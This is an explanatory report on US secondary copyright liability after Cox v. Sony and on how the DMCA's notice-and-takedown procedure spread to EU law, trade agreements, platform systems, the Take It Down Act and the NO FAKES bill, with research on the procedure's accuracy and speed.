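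Thomas read those precedents to make a provider contributorily liable only if it "intended that the provided service be used for infringement". A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement by actively encouraging it, as Grokster did, or that the service is tailored to infringement, meaning that it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful uses (the reverse of the Sony test). Knowing that some customers will infringe, or failing to stop them, is not enough. Thomas cited the Court's remarks in the *Ben Hur* and Grokster cases for this point. Cox had discouraged infringement, and people use the internet for many other things, so the labels had proved neither kind of intent.

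The labels replied that this would make the safe harbor pointless, because Congress would not have protected providers who close repeat infringers' accounts unless providers who don't could be liable. Thomas answered that the DMCA "merely creates new defenses from liability". Under Section 512, failing to meet the safe harbor's conditions must not count against a company that argues it did not infringe, so providers have no duty to adopt a repeat-infringer policy.

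Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, would have ruled for Cox under the common law of aiding and abetting. Under that law, intent can sometimes be inferred from what a person knew, such as when someone hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody. Cox knew far less, because a notice identified only a connection, and the infringer might have been anyone in the household or a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password. Some connections served whole universities, hospitals or smaller internet providers.

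Sotomayor's main objection concerned the safe harbor. Cox's own lawyer had conceded at oral argument that the safe harbor would do nothing in future under the rule the majority adopted. The majority still allowed liability for a provider that encourages infringement or designs its service for it, but Sotomayor pointed out that such a provider could hardly have reasonably implemented a policy against infringement, so the safe harbor would not protect it. In an extreme example quoted in Mondaq's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, she said a provider would face no liability for connecting a company that it knew ran a website hosting only illegal copies.

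Sotomayor is probably right about access providers and contributory liability, but that does not show that Congress in 1998 believed they were liable. By her own account, Congress did not know how far secondary liability reached, and a company may reasonably want protection even from a lawsuit it would have won. IPWatchdog's *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony* (2026), an opinion article, defends the result and cites the Solicitor General's warning that broader liability would press providers to cut off lawful users because of allegations tied to an account.

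Her objection is much weaker for hosts. Ochoa thinks they will keep their notice-and-takedown systems because they store copies and so may face direct liability, which requires no intent. They may also be vicariously liable, and the safe harbor covers both kinds of liability.

Ochoa nevertheless prefers Sotomayor's approach. Like Judge Stein in the OpenAI litigation, Ochoa distinguishes a one-time sale from a continuing service, and notes that Thomas did not address the difference. Ochoa also notes that the Ginsburg opinion Thomas cited for the word "tailored" does not contain it, and that Ginsburg did not say the two routes to liability were the only ones.

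### Which rules survived

The labels' campaign against access providers collapsed within months of the Cox ruling. In April 2026 they dropped suits seeking $2.6 billion from Verizon and $1.6 billion from Optimum, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Labels Drop Copyright Suits Against Verizon, Optimum After Cox Ruling* (2026). They later offered to drop a case against Grande Communications in which they had once won $46.8 million. Grande's sister company RCN told a New Jersey court that its case was the last of its kind, according to Van der Sar's *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit*.

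The Supreme Court was able to discard the 55-year-old knowledge test without overruling any of its own decisions because Congress had never enacted the test and the Court had never decided a case by applying it. The test had seemed secure. Ochoa writes that every federal appeals court to consider the issue had adopted it, although the courts disagreed over details. The Supreme Court had cited it with apparent approval in 2005. The justices discarded it despite widespread reliance on it. Copyright owners had paid monitoring companies to produce the notices it made valuable, and providers had built systems to process them.

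The Sony rule began with far less support, winning by one vote, but it came from the Supreme Court and was flexible enough to reinterpret. Stevens had written about the sale of copying equipment. In 2005 the Court recast his test as a rule about intent, and in 2026, in Cox, it applied the rule to a service. The rule has lasted 42 years partly because its meaning changed. Ronald Mann, writing the day after the Cox decision, expected Cox to be the leading statement of secondary copyright liability for at least a while.

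Cox also left vicarious liability in place, since the Court had declined to hear the labels' appeal on that point. DISH Network, a US pay-television company, had won a default judgment of about $42 million against Virtual Systems, a Ukrainian host that advertised "DMCA Ignored" services. The host asked a Seattle court to set the judgment aside because of Cox. Judge Barbara Jacobs Rothstein refused in late 2026, partly because the host had waited too long and partly because vicarious liability was enough by itself to support the judgment, according to Van der Sar's *Judge Won't Let 'DMCA-Ignored' Host Use Cox Ruling to Escape $42m Judgment*.

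Ochoa expects the next dispute to be over trademarks. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that a company is liable if it keeps supplying a customer it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing a trademark. That test is even broader than the one the Court rejected in Cox. Judges have a reason to keep the older test for trademarks, because trademark law rests on Congress's power over interstate commerce, while patent and copyright law share a different clause of the Constitution. But Ochoa predicts that defendants will ask judges to apply Cox anyway, and that the appeals courts will disagree about whether to do so.

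## How did a copyright procedure spread to the rest of the internet?

By March 2026, when the Supreme Court decided Cox, notice-and-takedown had spread well beyond American copyright law. European lawmakers had applied its central idea to illegal content of every kind. US negotiators had written its details into trade agreements, and large platforms had built private complaint systems that did more than Section 512 requires. Congress had adopted a similar procedure for intimate images, and two months after Cox a group of senators introduced a bill to create one for imitations of people's voices and faces. The evidence that these rules came from copyright is very strong in some cases and thin in others.

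### Europe's rule for all illegal content

Germany adopted a general liability rule for online services more than a year before Congress adopted its rule for copyright. Under Germany's Teleservices Act, in force from August 1997, a company was responsible for other people's content on its service only if it knew about the content and could reasonably be expected to block it. A company that merely provided access was not responsible. The law covered pornography and libel as well as piracy, probably because online services in Germany feared prosecutors as much as copyright owners. Bavarian authorities had investigated CompuServe over illegal pornography in Usenet groups. In 1998, a Munich court convicted Felix Somm, the former head of CompuServe's German business, despite the new law. A higher court acquitted him the next year.

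The European Commission proposed the E-Commerce Directive in November 1998, three weeks after Clinton signed the DMCA, and the EU adopted it in June 2000. The directive protects companies that carry, cache or host other people's material. Its conditions for hosts apply to any "illegal activity or information", so they cover libel and hate speech as well as piracy.

Those conditions are worded much like Section 512. Under both laws, a host keeps its protection if it has no "actual knowledge" of the problem and is not aware of "facts or circumstances from which" the problem "is apparent". Once it gains such knowledge, it must act "expeditiously" to remove the material or disable access to it. The two laws also have similar caching rules, including a condition against interfering with technology that collects data on how people use a page.

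The two groups of drafters are very unlikely to have chosen the same unusual phrases by chance, and the American text had been public for months before the Commission made its proposal. They could easily have decided separately, however, that a host should be liable only for what it knows about, since the old rule for bookstores and the German law both worked that way.

The German law plausibly influenced the directive's scope, but this is unproven, because the Commission also had its own reason to write a general rule. The directive was meant to make online trade easier across the fifteen member states of the time, and a rule confined to copyright would have left hosts facing fifteen different laws on libel and criminal content. The directive's conditions for hosts left out the German test of whether blocking was reasonable, and in 2001 Germany replaced its own wording with the directive's.

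The EU left out most of the procedure that Maya and Tom would have gone through. The directive does not say what a notice must contain, and it has no counter-notice, no repeat-infringer policy and no safe harbor for search engines. Member states could add their own procedures. Finland and Hungary adopted formal notices and counter-notices, but mainly for intellectual property, so the detailed procedure did not spread along with the general rule. The directive did go further than Section 512 in forbidding member states to impose any general duty to monitor users.

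### Trade agreements

US trade agreements included much more of the detail. In 2002 Congress told American negotiators to seek intellectual property terms that "reflect a standard of protection similar to that found in United States law". The agreements signed with Singapore and Chile in 2003 contained safe harbor provisions, as did later ones with Australia, several Central American countries, South Korea and others.

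These provisions list the same four kinds of service as Section 512, and they require a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts. A side letter to the Australian agreement sets out what a notice and a counter-notice should contain. Given the instruction from Congress, the four categories and the copied terms, there is no serious case that these provisions were developed independently of Section 512.

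Partner governments did not always implement the terms as the United States wanted. Australia limited its safe harbors to internet access companies and similar carriers, and in 2018 extended them to libraries, schools and some other institutions, but not to commercial platforms. Chile did not pass its law until 2010, and US trade officials have complained for years that it requires a court order before a host has to remove anything. Under Canada's notice-and-notice system, an access provider forwards the copyright owner's complaint to the subscriber and removes nothing. Canada kept that system under the 2018 agreement with the United States and Mexico, while Mexico adopted notice-and-takedown in 2020.

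The Trans-Pacific Partnership, signed by twelve countries in 2016, also included copyright safe harbors. After the United States withdrew in 2017, the other eleven countries kept most of the agreement but suspended the safe harbor provisions. This suggests that the provisions were there because American negotiators wanted them. It doesn't mean that the other countries rejected the idea, since several of them already had similar laws.

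Trade agreements spread the procedure to more countries, but their safe harbors cover only copyright and closely related rights. The United States' agreement with Mexico and Canada also has a provision that closely resembles Section 230, the other half of the American settlement of the 1990s, with an exception for intellectual property.

### Content ID and private complaint forms

Platforms could extend the procedure without new laws. In March 2007 the media company Viacom sued YouTube for more than $1 billion over clips that users had uploaded. That October YouTube introduced the system now called Content ID. A copyright owner gives YouTube a reference copy of a song or video, and the system converts it to a digital fingerprint, a compact set of data that identifies the recording. YouTube compares new uploads with these fingerprints. When it finds a match, the owner can block the video,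 track its audience or take its advertising revenue.

Content ID does more than Section 512 requires. It finds copies without waiting for a notice and lets an owner earn money from an infringing video by leaving it up. It also keeps blocked recordings from being posted again, a form of what is called staydown, whether required or voluntary. The EU later moved toward requiring something similar for copyright in Article 17 of its 2019 Copyright Directive.

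Content ID is still connected to the statute. An uploader can dispute a claim, and if the owner rejects the dispute, the uploader can appeal. The owner must then drop the claim or send a formal takedown notice under Section 512, which the uploader can answer with a counter-notice. YouTube clearly built the system around copyright law, although it was also responding to a lawsuit and to media companies whose programs it wanted to license.

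In 2025 YouTube began offering members of its partner program a tool that searches for videos that appear to use AI to imitate their faces, though no statute required it to. Members give YouTube a reference video and can ask it to remove any matches. YouTube had already run a similar system, Content ID, for songs and films for eighteen years, so it is reasonable to see the new tool as its descendant.

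Other complaint forms have different origins. In 2015 Google announced that it would remove nude images from its search results if they had been published without the consent of the people in them. It compared the policy to its practice of removing bank account numbers and signatures, and did not mention copyright. Some victims, however, had already been sending copyright notices, because a person who takes a picture of herself usually owns the copyright in it. Their complaint had nothing to do with copying, but the copyright procedure was available and hosts knew how to respond to it. The procedure did not help people whose former partners had taken the pictures.

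### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, finally gave Europe a detailed complaint procedure. It kept the directive's conditions for hosts almost word for word and added rules on "notice and action". A host must let anyone report content electronically. The report should include an explanation of why the content is illegal, its location, the sender's name and email address, and a statement of good-faith belief that the information is accurate. The host must decide in a timely way and tell the sender its decision.

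The conditions for immunity clearly come from Section 512 through the directive. The contents of the notice are weaker evidence of that influence, because almost any complaint form would ask where the material is and how to contact the complainant. European officials had also been working on notice procedures for years. A 2018 Commission recommendation on illegal content used the word "counter-notice", but the final law uses a different system for objections.

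Under the Digital Services Act, Tom would receive a statement of reasons when a host removed his picture. If the host was a platform above a certain size, he would have at least six months to complain to it for free, and the platform could not leave the decision entirely to software. He could then take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, although that body's decision would not bind the platform. He would not have to agree to be sued. The same rights apply when a platform removes something for breaking its own terms, and Section 512 does not cover those removals.

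The European law also expects the host to decide whether the content is illegal, whereas Section 512 doesn't require it to judge a complaint. Under the European law, a notice counts as knowledge only if a careful host could recognize the illegality without detailed legal analysis, which is fairly close to what Judge Whyte wrote in Netcom.

China generalized the copyright procedure in stages. Regulations issued in 2006 set up notices and counter-notices for online copyright complaints. A 2009 law on civil wrongs extended the duty to act on notices to other injuries, including libel. The Civil Code of 2020 added a general counter-notice, after which the material is restored unless the complainant sues. This rule closely resembles Section 512, and the order of the three laws suggests that the general procedure grew out of the copyright one.

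### The Take It Down Act

In the United States, Section 230 had long protected hosts from most claims over users' posts, so people whose intimate images were posted without consent had little legal leverage over hosts. President Donald Trump signed the Take It Down Act on May 19, 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* explains that the law makes publishing such images a crime and gives platforms new duties. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC 2026), which protects US consumers, began enforcing the platform duties a year after the signing. A platform that receives a valid request must remove the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours or risk a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation. The law covers both real images and those made or altered with AI.

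According to Inside Privacy, a legal blog, the duties apply to services that mainly provide a forum for users' content and to those that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate images. They do not apply to email or broadband providers. In September 2026, the FTC was asking people to report platforms that had missed the deadline, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026).

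There is reasonable evidence that copyright law was a source for the TAKE IT DOWN Act. *Sen. Cruz’s Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake ‘Revenge Porn’*, a Senate Commerce Committee press release about an earlier attempt to pass the bill, said that it would require social media companies to have "notice and takedown processes", the usual name for the copyright procedure. Playboy, whose lawsuit over subscribers' uploads helped to start the safe harbor debate in 1993, now has to take removal requests under the Act. Its *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)* asks for a signature, the location of the image, a good-faith statement and contact details, all of which Section 512 also requires.

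None of this proves that the drafters worked from Section 512, because a removal form needs most of those items regardless. But when Trump signed the Act, the law firm Proskauer's *Take It Down Act Signed into Law* suggested that companies consider handling the new requests with the systems they had already built for the DMCA. Even if the drafters invented their procedure independently, many requests would still pass through offices and software set up for copyright complaints.

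Unlike Section 512, the Act imposes a duty on platforms and penalizes them for failing to perform it. It also has no counter-notice. The Regulatory Review's *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) suggests that Congress may have left it out deliberately, to avoid harming victims a second time. This is a good reason when the complaint is accurate, since a few days back online could do severe damage, but the omission leaves people with no statutory way to contest a false complaint. The article also notes that the Act imposes no liability for fraudulent notices. The Act does protect platforms that remove images in good faith, so they have a strong reason to remove whatever someone reports.

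The Act's staydown rule probably owes more to child protection than to copyright. According to Inside Privacy, the Act requires "reasonable efforts" to remove known identical copies, while the FTC states more firmly in its guidance that platforms must find and remove duplicates. The agency also advises them to consider hashing, which turns an image into a short code that a computer can compare with the codes of other images. It recommends sharing the codes with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and with StopNCII.org, a service for victims of intimate image abuse. Technology companies were already sharing such codes to find images of child sexual abuse.

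### The NO FAKES bill

The NO FAKES Act of 2026 (Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act) openly copies the DMCA. The bill grew out of performers' and record labels' complaints about AI imitations, but it would give everyone a property right over digital replicas of their voice and appearance. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, lists supporters including the main record labels' association, the film studios' association, the actors' union, YouTube and OpenAI.

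The sponsors of the NO FAKES Act added the copyright procedure gradually. A 2023 discussion draft had no safe harbors, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1 Digital Replicas Report* (2024). The Office concluded in that report that a system like Section 512 of the DMCA could be effective for replicas, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Recommends Unassignable Federal Right to Digital Replicas* (2024). Later versions of the bill required removal after a notice but gave uploaders no formal way to object, which open-internet groups criticized. The 2026 version has a counter-notice "modeled off" the DMCA, according to the law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*.

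The committee's version of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) supports that account. Complaints go to an agent listed in a public Copyright Office directory, and a court clerk can issue a subpoena to identify an uploader. A counter-notice must say that the host removed the material because of "mistake or misidentification", the same phrase as in Section 512.

The bill would make objecting to a takedown harder than it is under copyright law. Suppose Tom posts a satirical video that uses a clone of Maya's voice, and she sends the host a notice, which she can sign electronically. Tom has to sign his counter-notice by hand in front of a notary, explain briefly why the satire exclusion applies, and agree to be sued in federal court. Even then, the host can choose whether to restore the video, and the bill, unlike Section 512, puts no legal pressure on it to do so. If the host does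 restore the video, it must wait at least 14 days, and the bill sets no deadline.

But Maya would face a much more serious penalty for a careless notice. She would have to state that none of the bill's exclusions applies. If she had not considered them in good faith, the law would treat her statement as a knowing misrepresentation, and she could owe $25,000 or Tom's actual losses and legal costs, whichever is greater. Tom would face the same penalty for a careless counter-notice.

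The bill also requires staydown, meaning that after a valid notice, a service that mainly hosts users' uploads must remove later copies that match the replica's digital fingerprint. The match must be so precise that a mistaken one is practically impossible, and the bill gives a cryptographic hash as an example. Changing a single pixel of a picture changes its cryptographic hash, so a service that relied on this method would miss copies with even slight edits. The bill says services don't otherwise have to monitor for replicas.

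Some changes suggest that the drafters had learned from the copyright cases. Cox lost its whole safe harbor over its repeat-infringer policy. Under the bill, a service that needs such a policy would risk liability only for material posted by the account holder it failed to remove. The bill also excludes internet access providers, such as Cox, altogether.

The bill would also make a company liable for a product designed primarily to make unauthorized replicas of particular people, a product with little other commercial use, or one the company marketed for that purpose. The DMCA uses almost the same test for devices that break the digital locks on copyrighted works. A general-purpose AI model would normally avoid liability even if some users misused it, much as the video recorder did under the Sony test. This is probably one reason OpenAI can comfortably support the bill.

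The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by a unanimous voice vote on June 18, 2026 (Donaldson, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, 2026), and it went onto the Senate calendar on June 24. The House Judiciary Committee had not taken up its own version by then. On September 30 Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, who had voted for it in committee, objected (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). He was concerned about free speech, including satire like *The Onion*'s. The bill excludes satire, but a host that receives a complaint about a satirical video has little reason to risk leaving it up.

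Cruz himself had sponsored the Take It Down Act, which Senator Cory Booker had once blocked in the same way. It became law with fewer protections for uploaders than the NO FAKES bill has, probably because far fewer people are willing to defend publishing intimate images than to defend parody.

### Which parts traveled

| | Section 512 | Digital Services Act | Take It Down Act | NO FAKES bill (not law) |
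|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | Copyright | All illegal content | Intimate images published without consent, real or AI-made | Unauthorized digital replicas of a voice or appearance |
| **Deadline** | "Expeditiously" | Timely decision; "expeditiously" to keep immunity | 48 hours | As soon as technologically and practically feasible |
| **Counter-notice** | Yes; material returns in 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues | No, but there are internal appeals and outside dispute bodies | No | Yes, with a notarized signature; the host may restore after at least 14 days |
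| **Staydown** | No | No general duty, though courts can order removal of copies | Reasonable efforts against known identical copies | Fingerprint matching on services that mainly host user uploads |
| **Enforcer** | Copyright owners, in court | The Commission for the largest platforms; national regulators for most others | FTC | People with rights in the voice or appearance, in court |
| **Penalty** | Loss of the safe harbor, then ordinary copyright liability | Up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover | Up to $53,088 per violation | For a service, $25,000 per work, or up to $750,000 without a good-faith effort to comply; actual losses and profits if greater |

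All of these laws share the basic sequence of complaint, knowledge and prompt removal. The counter-notice spread less widely. It reached the trade agreements and Chinese law, but the EU replaced it with appeals, Congress left it out of the Take It Down Act, and the sponsors of the NO FAKES bill added it only in the third year of drafting. The people who press for a takedown law are usually those harmed by the material, and they gain nothing from a counter-notice. The 1998 bargain included one partly because online services wanted protection from their own customers as well as from copyright owners.

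Section 512 does not require staydown, but both of the newer American texts include a limited form of it. Cheap and reliable matching technology, which did not exist in 1998, explains this better than anything in the DMCA.

Outside copyright, lawmakers also had to give companies a reason to comply. The Take It Down Act created penalties for a regulator to enforce. The NO FAKES bill would create a new property right, and it includes a provision classifying it as an intellectual property law so that Section 230 could not block lawsuits. Its sponsors would thus use Section 230's exception for intellectual property, which made Section 512 necessary, to bring digital replicas under similar rules.

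## How well has notice-and-takedown worked?

Lawmakers copied notice-and-takedown before anyone had much evidence about how it worked. Section 512 doesn't require copyright owners to publish their notices or hosts to publish their responses, so most of them are private. Researchers have relied heavily on Lumen, a public archive that Wendy Seltzer founded in 2002. Google and a few other companies voluntarily send it the notices they receive. Other researchers have posted material themselves and complained about it to see how hosts responded.

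### Are the complaints accurate?

*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) is the most detailed study of the notices. It covers all 288,675 notices that Lumen received from May to October 2013, which contained more than 108 million requests. The researchers and a team of law students checked a random sample of 1,826 requests by hand, comparing the work named in each request with the material at the listed address.

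In 4.2 percent of the sampled requests, the reported material was plainly not the copyrighted work. A music trade association trying to remove songs by the singer Usher reported a film called *The House of Usher*, and a company acting for HBO reported an episode of *New Girl* as a copy of *Girls*. Across all 108 million requests, that rate implies about 4.5 million mistakes of this kind in six months. In total, 28.4 percent of the sample raised some question about validity. Some requests didn't clearly identify the work or the copy, some targeted what might have been fair use, and a few had nothing to do with copyright.

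The 28.4 percent figure includes requests that raise a fair use question but may still be correct, so it is not an error rate. The 4.2 percent figure is closer to one but is probably too low. In about a quarter of cases, the reviewers could not examine the material, usually because it was no longer available, and assumed the request was valid.

Almost all the requests concerned Google's web search, where a successful notice removes a link but leaves the file in place. Over two-thirds of the requests concerned torrent and file-search sites, which supports the entertainment companies' claim that they mostly pursue piracy services. The data are now thirteen years old and don't cover YouTube. Google also helped to fund the work, though Urban and colleagues say it had no influence on the methods or results.

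Software produced most of these notices, and some senders did not check the software often enough. MarkMonitor, the company whose notices the record labels later used against Cox, sent more than 57,000 requests about links to file-sharing sites that had closed at least eight months earlier. These errors don't show that its notices to Cox were wrong, because it found those infringements by a different method.

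People make mistakes in takedown requests too. Urban and colleagues also coded 1,732 requests to Google's image search, mostly from individuals and small businesses, and found that 70.2 percent were questionable. One person had sent more than half of the requests, all on grounds that copyright doesn't cover. Without that person's requests, 36.8 percent were questionable, still a higher share than for the automated notices.

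For many companies, however, the system worked much as Congress had planned. Urban and colleagues confidentially surveyed or interviewed nearly three dozen online services and notice senders. Most of the services received few notices, and their staff still read them. Services that received hundreds of thousands or more had automated their responses, and some had added filters or let trusted copyright owners remove material directly. Smaller services worried that courts or copyright owners would come to expect the same measures from them, which they could not afford.

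### What happens to a false complaint?

In 2004 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom tested whether providers would notice a false complaint. It posted a text by the novelist Multatuli with ten Dutch providers. Multatuli died in 1887, so the copyright had long expired. The group then invented a society that claimed to own the rights, and complained to the providers from a Hotmail address. Seven of the ten removed the text.

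Ten providers is a very small sample, and Dutch law at the time had no detailed notice procedure like the American one. But anyone who looked up the author would have seen that the complaint was false. A provider that removes the text anyway is unlikely to investigate a harder case, such as whether Tom's license for Maya's photograph was valid.

The counter-notice is supposed to correct such mistakes in the United States. The services that Urban and colleagues interviewed said users rarely send one, and the coded samples showed no counter-notices. The samples are weak evidence, because a search engine has no duty to tell a website's owner that it has removed a link. The interviews are more persuasive, since few users would want to risk a lawsuit.

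A takedown can keep material offline when timing matters, even if the user has good legal advice. *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law* (Sag, 2017) describes how YouTube removed several of John McCain's campaign advertisements during the 2008 presidential race after doubtful copyright claims over short news clips. The campaign had a strong fair use argument but no one to present it to, and ten days passed before the videos returned.

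### How fast does material come down?

A test that had little to do with the copyright industries shows the procedure's speed most clearly. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used AI to make nude images of five women who do not exist. After checking that the faces matched no real person, they posted each image ten times on X, formerly Twitter, from ten new accounts. They reported 25 of the posts through X's copyright form and the other 25 through its form for nonconsensual nudity.

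X removed all 25 images reported through its copyright process, which was built for works such as films and songs. Removal took about 20 hours on average and never more than 25, and X temporarily suspended the accounts that had posted the images. In three weeks, it removed none of the images reported through its process for nonconsensual nudity, although its own rules banned them.

The most likely explanation is that X risked copyright liability if it ignored the first group of reports, but in 2024 faced very little legal risk from ignoring the second. The experiment can't prove this, because the two forms asked for different information. X also handled reports in batches, removing all the reported copies of one image within minutes of each other, so the 25 removals are closer to five independent cases. The test covered one company and posts that hardly anyone saw. Even so, chance is very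 unlikely to explain 25 removals in one group and none in the other.

The same result also shows how little X checked. The copyright complaints came from invented people with randomly generated addresses, and they concerned machine-generated images, which US copyright law probably doesn't protect. When Li and colleagues tried a shorter complaint beforehand, X asked for more information, but it removed the image once the form was complete. Much like the Dutch providers, X checked the paperwork and accepted the claim.

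Copyright complaints also work poorly for real victims, even those who took the pictures themselves. X sends the whole complaint, including the victim's name and street address, to the person who posted the image, who may be the abuser. When the researchers reported one copy of an image, X left identical copies online, even on the same account.

Other websites are much slower than X. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Law of One's Own*, studied more than 54,000 copyright notices about intimate images, covering over 85 million web addresses, and tracked whether the reported pages were still online. Only 5.39 percent were offline within 48 hours, and the median page took more than 45 days to disappear. Google was faster, dropping more than half of the pages containing private images, as opposed to commercial pornography, from its search results within 48 hours. Most of the sites reported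 most often for private images were small.

These figures may exaggerate how often hosts ignored complaints. The notices came from Lumen, which mostly records requests to Google. Li and colleagues explain that victims typically complain to the host first, but the archive doesn't show whether or when they did. Some hosts may never have received a complaint, and the DMCA has little force over others because they are outside the United States.

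### Did Congress strike the right balance?

Copyright owners' main complaint is that removed files come back. On one day in April 2015, Fox sent a single website 697 notices about copies of the film *Kingsman: The Secret Service*, according to the Copyright Alliance. Three months later, Fox sent the same site another 881. The notices didn't solve Fox's problem, but this example doesn't show how many copies there would have been without them.

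Congress expected technology to help, so Section 512 protects services only if they accommodate "standard technical measures." A measure qualifies only if copyright owners and services have broadly agreed on it, and they have never agreed on any, so the condition has had no effect. YouTube's Content ID is a private system and does not qualify.

The U.S. Copyright Office spent more than four years reviewing Section 512 and received over 92,000 comments (*Section 512 Study*). In May 2020 it concluded that the system was "unbalanced" (*Copyright Office Releases Report on Section 512*, 2020), but it did not recommend wholesale changes. It thought courts had made the safe harbors too easy to keep, and it asked Congress to clarify when a host has "red flag" knowledge. It took no position on a staydown duty, saying the idea needed more study.

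Part of the Office's reasoning was weak. Online services generally called Section 512 a success, while copyright owners were almost uniformly dissatisfied. The Office took this disagreement as a sign that the law was not achieving the balance Congress intended, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Copyright Office Weighs in on "Unbalanced" DMCA Safe Harbor System*. But one side may be unhappy with a fair compromise because it wanted more. The continuing scale of online piracy was better evidence, although piracy might be just as common under a stricter law.

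The comparison also treated the law as a bargain between two industries, as the negotiators had in the 1990s. Techdirt's *Does The US Copyright Office Not Know That Copyright Policy's Main Stakeholders* (2020) objected that this left out the public. According to Authors Alliance's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Section 512* (2020), user groups had told the Office that Section 512 did too little for people whose material is removed by mistake. But the Library Copyright Alliance (2020), which represents library associations, told Congress it was glad the Office had recognized abuse of takedown notices as a serious problem.

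The two complaints can both be true. A company can remove a lawful video and still fail to stop a pirated film from returning, because no one has to look closely at the material in either case.

### Has the procedure replaced copyright law?

Sag argues that online, notice-and-takedown has displaced much of substantive copyright law, the rules about which uses are lawful. Before the internet, publishers, broadcasters and their insurers decided what reached the public, and they asked whether a use was legal. Changes in the law therefore affected what people saw. For example, when the Supreme Court held in 1994 that a commercial parody could be fair use, television networks became more willing to use other people's footage in comedy programs.

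Under notice-and-takedown, a host has little reason to ask whether material is lawful, before or after publication. Sag's example is a karaoke version of a Taylor Swift song that a user posted on YouTube in 2014. It infringed copyright, but it could stay up until someone complained. If someone complained about a lawful video, YouTube would have just as little reason to check. Private systems such as Content ID go further, because the platform and the copyright owners choose what the software blocks, and users' rights depend largely on the terms they have agreed to.

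Online platforms let through more infringement than a traditional publisher would, but also more new and unexpected speech. They also remove lawful speech, and there is no common measure for weighing that loss against the new speech, so Sag doesn't claim that platforms are simply worse than publishers.

Sag's argument fits the largest platforms best. The interviews suggest that at most services a person still reads the notices, although that person may not resolve doubts in the user's favor. Copyright law still has some influence even on YouTube, since platforms built their private systems partly to avoid lawsuits. But the argument matters for anyone who copies the procedure into another field. A legislator may define the unlawful material carefully, with exceptions for satire or news, and still find that hosts decide most cases by whether somebody complained.

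### The first months of the Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act legally required platforms to act on the kind of report that X had ignored. Just before the requirements for platforms took effect on May 19, 2026, the head of the FTC wrote to the chief executives of twelve companies about them. By May 20, the agency had also sent warning letters to a dozen websites, according to Newsroom America.

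The early evidence is about reporting forms more than removals. For *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, Indicator checked the forms on 16 apps and platforms three times in the week before the deadline. In June the Applied Social Media Lab (2026), a Harvard group, criticized platforms for offering victims no human support after a report and for publishing too little about what they do. It also found that some reports hide an image only from the person who reported it. This would look like a removal to the victim, so anyone measuring compliance needs to check from a second account.

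Neither review shows how many images platforms have removed, how quickly, or how many of the complaints were false, and the Act doesn't require platforms to publish those numbers. The EU's Digital Services Act makes online platforms send the reasons for their removals to a public database. Repeating the X experiment would be a good test of the American law, because the nudity form should now work about as fast as the copyright form.

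In *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*, Hindi (2026) reports that Li expects legal pressure to work but warns that fast removals may take down other material too. Li also points out that victims must still search for the images, report them, and start again when they appear on another site.

### Strengths, weaknesses and the price of a false notice

Notice-and-takedown is fast on large platforms that fear liability. Copyright owners can use it without a lawyer, and it can handle millions of complaints, which no court could. Urban and colleagues found that copyright owners and online services both considered it essential, though the copyright owners thought it inadequate against large-scale piracy.

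Notice-and-takedown is cheap because nobody has to decide whether a complaint is right, but this also makes it inaccurate. It doesn't stop files from returning because a notice covers only particular copies, so each new upload needs another notice. Matching software can fix much of that problem, but it costs money and can't determine whether a use is fair.

Stronger penalties for false notices could improve accuracy, but the existing penalty is weak. In 2007 Stephanie Lenz sued Universal Music after it had YouTube remove a home video of her toddler dancing to a Prince song. The Ninth Circuit held that copyright owners must consider fair use before sending a notice, but that they are not liable if they sincerely believe the use is not fair use, even if they are wrong. The case lasted more than a decade before the parties settled, so few people would sue over a similar removal.

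The court also said that an owner could be liable for willful blindness, meaning deliberately avoiding the truth. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2020), the Copyright Office thought even this went too far. It read the law as punishing only owners who actually know the material is lawful, and thought a lower standard could deter honest complaints. Urban and colleagues instead recommended making senders swear that the infringement claim itself is accurate, making damages easier to win, and letting hosts restore material without the ten-day wait.

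The Office's concern is reasonable for someone like Maya, who may send one notice in her life and could be seriously harmed by a mistake. It is much weaker for a company that sends millions of notices and could pay someone to check a sample of them. The NO FAKES bill's penalty for careless notices would apply to both, but it might frighten Maya more.

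## Why do some early rules last and others fade?

Section 512 has lasted for 28 years although its faults are well known, and legislators still borrow from it. Other rules from the same kind of dispute did much worse. A 1992 law on digital tape recorders covers almost nothing that people now use to play music, and a warning system that entertainment companies and internet providers launched in 2013 closed after four years. Section 512 may have lasted because it was a better rule, or because it got ahead early and each copy made the next one more likely. Economists developed the second explanation to explain why some technologies prevail, and political scientists and lawyers later applied it to laws.

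### Increasing returns

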